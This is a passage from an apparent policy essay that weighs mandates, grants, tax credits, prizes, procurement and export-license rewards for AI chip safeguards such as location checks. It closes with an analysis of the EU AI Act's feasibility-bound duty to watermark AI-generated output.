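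But a change of a tenth is an arbitrary test, and F could easily be off by a factor of three. F is also the number a government controls most directly. If officials change nothing else because of the safeguard, F is close to zero, and the original balance rises from +3 to +15. Even with the benefit halved, the balance is then +2.5. If officials open up exports because of the safeguard and F reaches 100, the original balance drops to −25.

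For location checks, Nvidia's recent work raises Pf, because the software exists without a law, and lowers C. With invented values again (Pm = 0.9, Pf = 0.8, B = 100, C = 2, F = 30), the mandate has a net benefit of 5. Raising F to 100 turns that into a net loss of 2, so a mandate that costs little and is likely to work can still do net harm if people trust it too much.

The formula is a simplification that treats a mechanism as either working or not and ignores how long each route takes. It assumes that research funding alone never creates false assurance, although officials could trust a voluntary safeguard too much as well. A government can also fund research first and require the result later, in which case the choice is mostly about timing.

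### Mechanisms that still need research

Meters, hardware licenses and flexible guarantees score worse on nearly every criterion. No complete prototype exists, and the opponent may be a state. Even *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, which expresses confidence that some version is feasible, says that early versions "may need to compromise on security." A short deadline would push companies to ship these early versions, so Pm would be low. F would be high, because a state that had secretly broken a hardware license could train models while its rivals believed it was complying.

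People can easily misapply evidence for one mechanism to another. Reuters reported that Foster was planning a bill with two parts, one to track chips and one to stop unlicensed chips from starting up. Independent experts agreed with Foster that tracking technology was readily available. A lock that holds while a hostile government has the chip in its laboratory is much harder to build.

The benefit could be much greater than catching smugglers, however. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier." Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes it as a request for help building the tools to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary. The signatories fear that AI systems will speed up AI research until people can no longer understand or control the results. They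 asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing that research. They say these tools do not exist yet (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

The statement is good evidence that people close to the technology want such tools, but it is not an argument for requiring them. The blogger thezvi, who endorses the request, reads it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* as a call to prepare for future coordination rather than to change the pace now. Chip meters are also only one option, since a country could verify an agreement with inspectors or devices on data-center cables. Even a very large B does not by itself justify a mandate, because the formula multiplies B by the difference between Pm and Pf. If a mandate would hardly improve the odds, a huge benefit is mainly a reason to spend more on research.

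A mandate could improve the odds by making chipmakers help, which grants cannot do. It need not require a finished product. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) distinguishes substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. The paper argues that requiring too much evidence before regulating can block the rules that would produce that evidence, and it points to tobacco and fossil fuel companies that called for more research to delay action.

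The paper is about AI policy in general, but its argument applies well to chip safeguards. Congress could require chipmakers to give vetted researchers sample chips and firmware documentation, build test versions by set dates, and report every successful attack. Companies can do all of that today, and officials can check whether they have. The argument does not extend to requiring the safeguard itself, because it depends on the fact that a rule for gathering evidence does little damage if the evidence turns out to be bad.

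In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock propose that governments build expertise, gather information and write flexible legal powers now, while avoiding heavy rules. They say this would cost taxpayers money but place only negligible burdens on AI companies. For chips, this approach would mean creating a legal power to require a mechanism later. Like the optional "enhancements" in the Chip Security Act, such a power would give companies little reason to invest.

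Congress could instead write a trigger into the law, for example by having the requirement take effect three years after any company's mechanism survives a public attack test. Chipmakers opposed to the requirement would still have reason to delay, but one company's success would make it apply to all of them. A firm with a good design would gain by passing the test, as catalyst makers did in the 1970s.

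### Other ways to get the technology

Research funding is unlikely to create false assurance, and a government could easily afford even the highest cost estimate for a working flexible guarantee. Grants work best for the parts that outsiders can build without a chipmaker's help.

**Tax credits** target companies that already have plenty of money. *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) proposes rewards for AI safety in place of mandates and takes the 1983 Orphan Drug Act as a model. That law's tax credit encouraged drug companies to work on rare diseases, and regulators approved hundreds of treatments over the following decades. Arbel argues that the companies could already afford the research and that the credit changed how they spent additional money. Nvidia is in a similar position, but it could also claim the credit for security features that cloud customers already pay for, so a legislature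 would have to define narrowly which work qualifies.

**Prizes** pay only for results. In 2004 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, offered $1 million for a driverless vehicle that could finish a desert course, and none did. A year later it doubled the prize and five vehicles finished. A prize suits chip safeguards if the organizers can define success, which for a security feature means surviving attack. It may be better to pay the attackers, because a bounty of a few million dollars for anyone who can copy a key out of a Blackwell chip would reveal more about location checks than another feasibility study.

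**Procurement** lets a government require a feature only in what it buys. Arbel cites Operation Warp Speed, in which the US government used its purchasing power to speed up COVID-19 vaccines. The government could buy a few thousand chips in tamper-evident enclosures for sensitive work and learn how often they give false alarms. It probably could not move the whole market through its purchases, because cloud companies buy far more AI chips than agencies do. The government ordered Clipper phones, but few other people bought them.

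**Easier export licenses** may be the strongest reward, because chipmakers want foreign sales more than grants. The AI Diffusion Framework, a set of US export rules announced in January 2025, would have required extensive security measures at some foreign data centers that ran restricted models. The Trump administration dropped it that May, so a company that had started to invest would have lost its reward. Nvidia reportedly offers a similar reward in Southeast Asia, where official partner status depends on monitoring.

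Easier licensing is also the policy that makes false assurance most harmful, because it rewards a safeguard by allowing more chips that depend on it to be shipped. The government could limit the damage by relaxing rules in small steps, tying each step to the results of independent attacks on the safeguard, and keeping the power to reverse it. However, a reversal would not recover chips that had already been delivered.

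Arbel's remaining idea is **prestige**. He would give a presidential medal to perhaps three organizations a year and publish a safety leaderboard. He cites a study that put the benefits of the Baldrige Award, a federal prize for quality, at about 820 times its cost, and a workplace safety program whose members have injury rates around 50 percent below their industries' averages. Neither figure is strong evidence, because NIST, which runs the award, commissioned the study, and employers with safe workplaces are the most likely to join a safety program.

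Arbel opens with the example of Volvo, which gave its three-point seat belt to the whole industry in 1959 and built a reputation on safety. A driver who buys a safer car protects himself, but a data center gains little from proving its location to the US government. Rewards that depend on customer demand should therefore encourage protection against theft more than location checks.

Arbel recommends rewards partly because he saw little political support for mandates, which was a fair reading in April 2026. By December, leaders in both houses had agreed to put three chip measures into the defense bill, so politics is a weaker reason to avoid mandates for chips than for AI models. Rewards can still encourage companies to go beyond the minimum, which mandates cannot do.

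### Feasibility qualifiers and the EU marking duty

Legislators who are unsure about a technology often require it only as far as it is feasible. The European Union did this in Article 50(2) of its AI Act, which requires providers of generative AI to mark their output so that software can detect it as AI-generated. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible." Providers may take into account the type of content, the cost and the generally acknowledged state of the art.

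The duty took effect on August 2, 2026, but an amending law gave systems already on the European market four more months, as Ball (2026) explains in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*. That period ended on December 2, and a provider that fails to comply now risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky (2026) in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*.

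Text is the hardest kind of content to mark because it has nowhere to hide a label, so a watermark influences the model's choice of words. In a simple version, the software splits the possible next words into two equal groups, with a new split each time, and nudges the model to choose from the favored group 60 percent of the time instead of 50. A marked text of 20 words would contain 12 favored words on average instead of 10, but unmarked text would contain at least 12 about one time in four. At 200 words, the average would be 120 instead of 100, and unmarked text would reach 120 less than one time in 300. Short texts therefore need a stronger nudge, which can make the writing worse.

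Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, reports that companies' efforts to label AI content were largely voluntary before August. Anthropic then announced that future Claude models would watermark their text, and said that other major providers were doing the same to comply with the Act. A co-chair of the group that drafted the accompanying code of practice says quality suffers only in texts shorter than about 150 words.

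The EU duty is a feasibility-bound standard, and it has turned a known technique into general practice, which is what such standards do best. It has not solved the adversary problem, because someone who wants to hide the use of AI can rewrite the text or run it through a model that leaves no mark, and the original provider will still have complied. Readers may then take unmarked text for human writing, which gives them false assurance. Ball adds that most people lack access to the detectors, so someone who receives a marked image in a group chat learns nothing from the mark.

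The wording of Article 50(2) still has one clear advantage over the Chip Security Act, because its "state of the art" standard changes as technology improves, whereas the American bill fixes what counts as feasible on the day it becomes law. If one company finds a watermark that survives rewriting and others accept that it works, regulators can start to expect it from everyone. A company might respond by keeping a good method secret, and lawyers will argue over what counts as "generally acknowledged". A chip law could reduce both problems by having an independent laboratory decide each year which location checks had survived attack, and requiring new exports to meet that standard.
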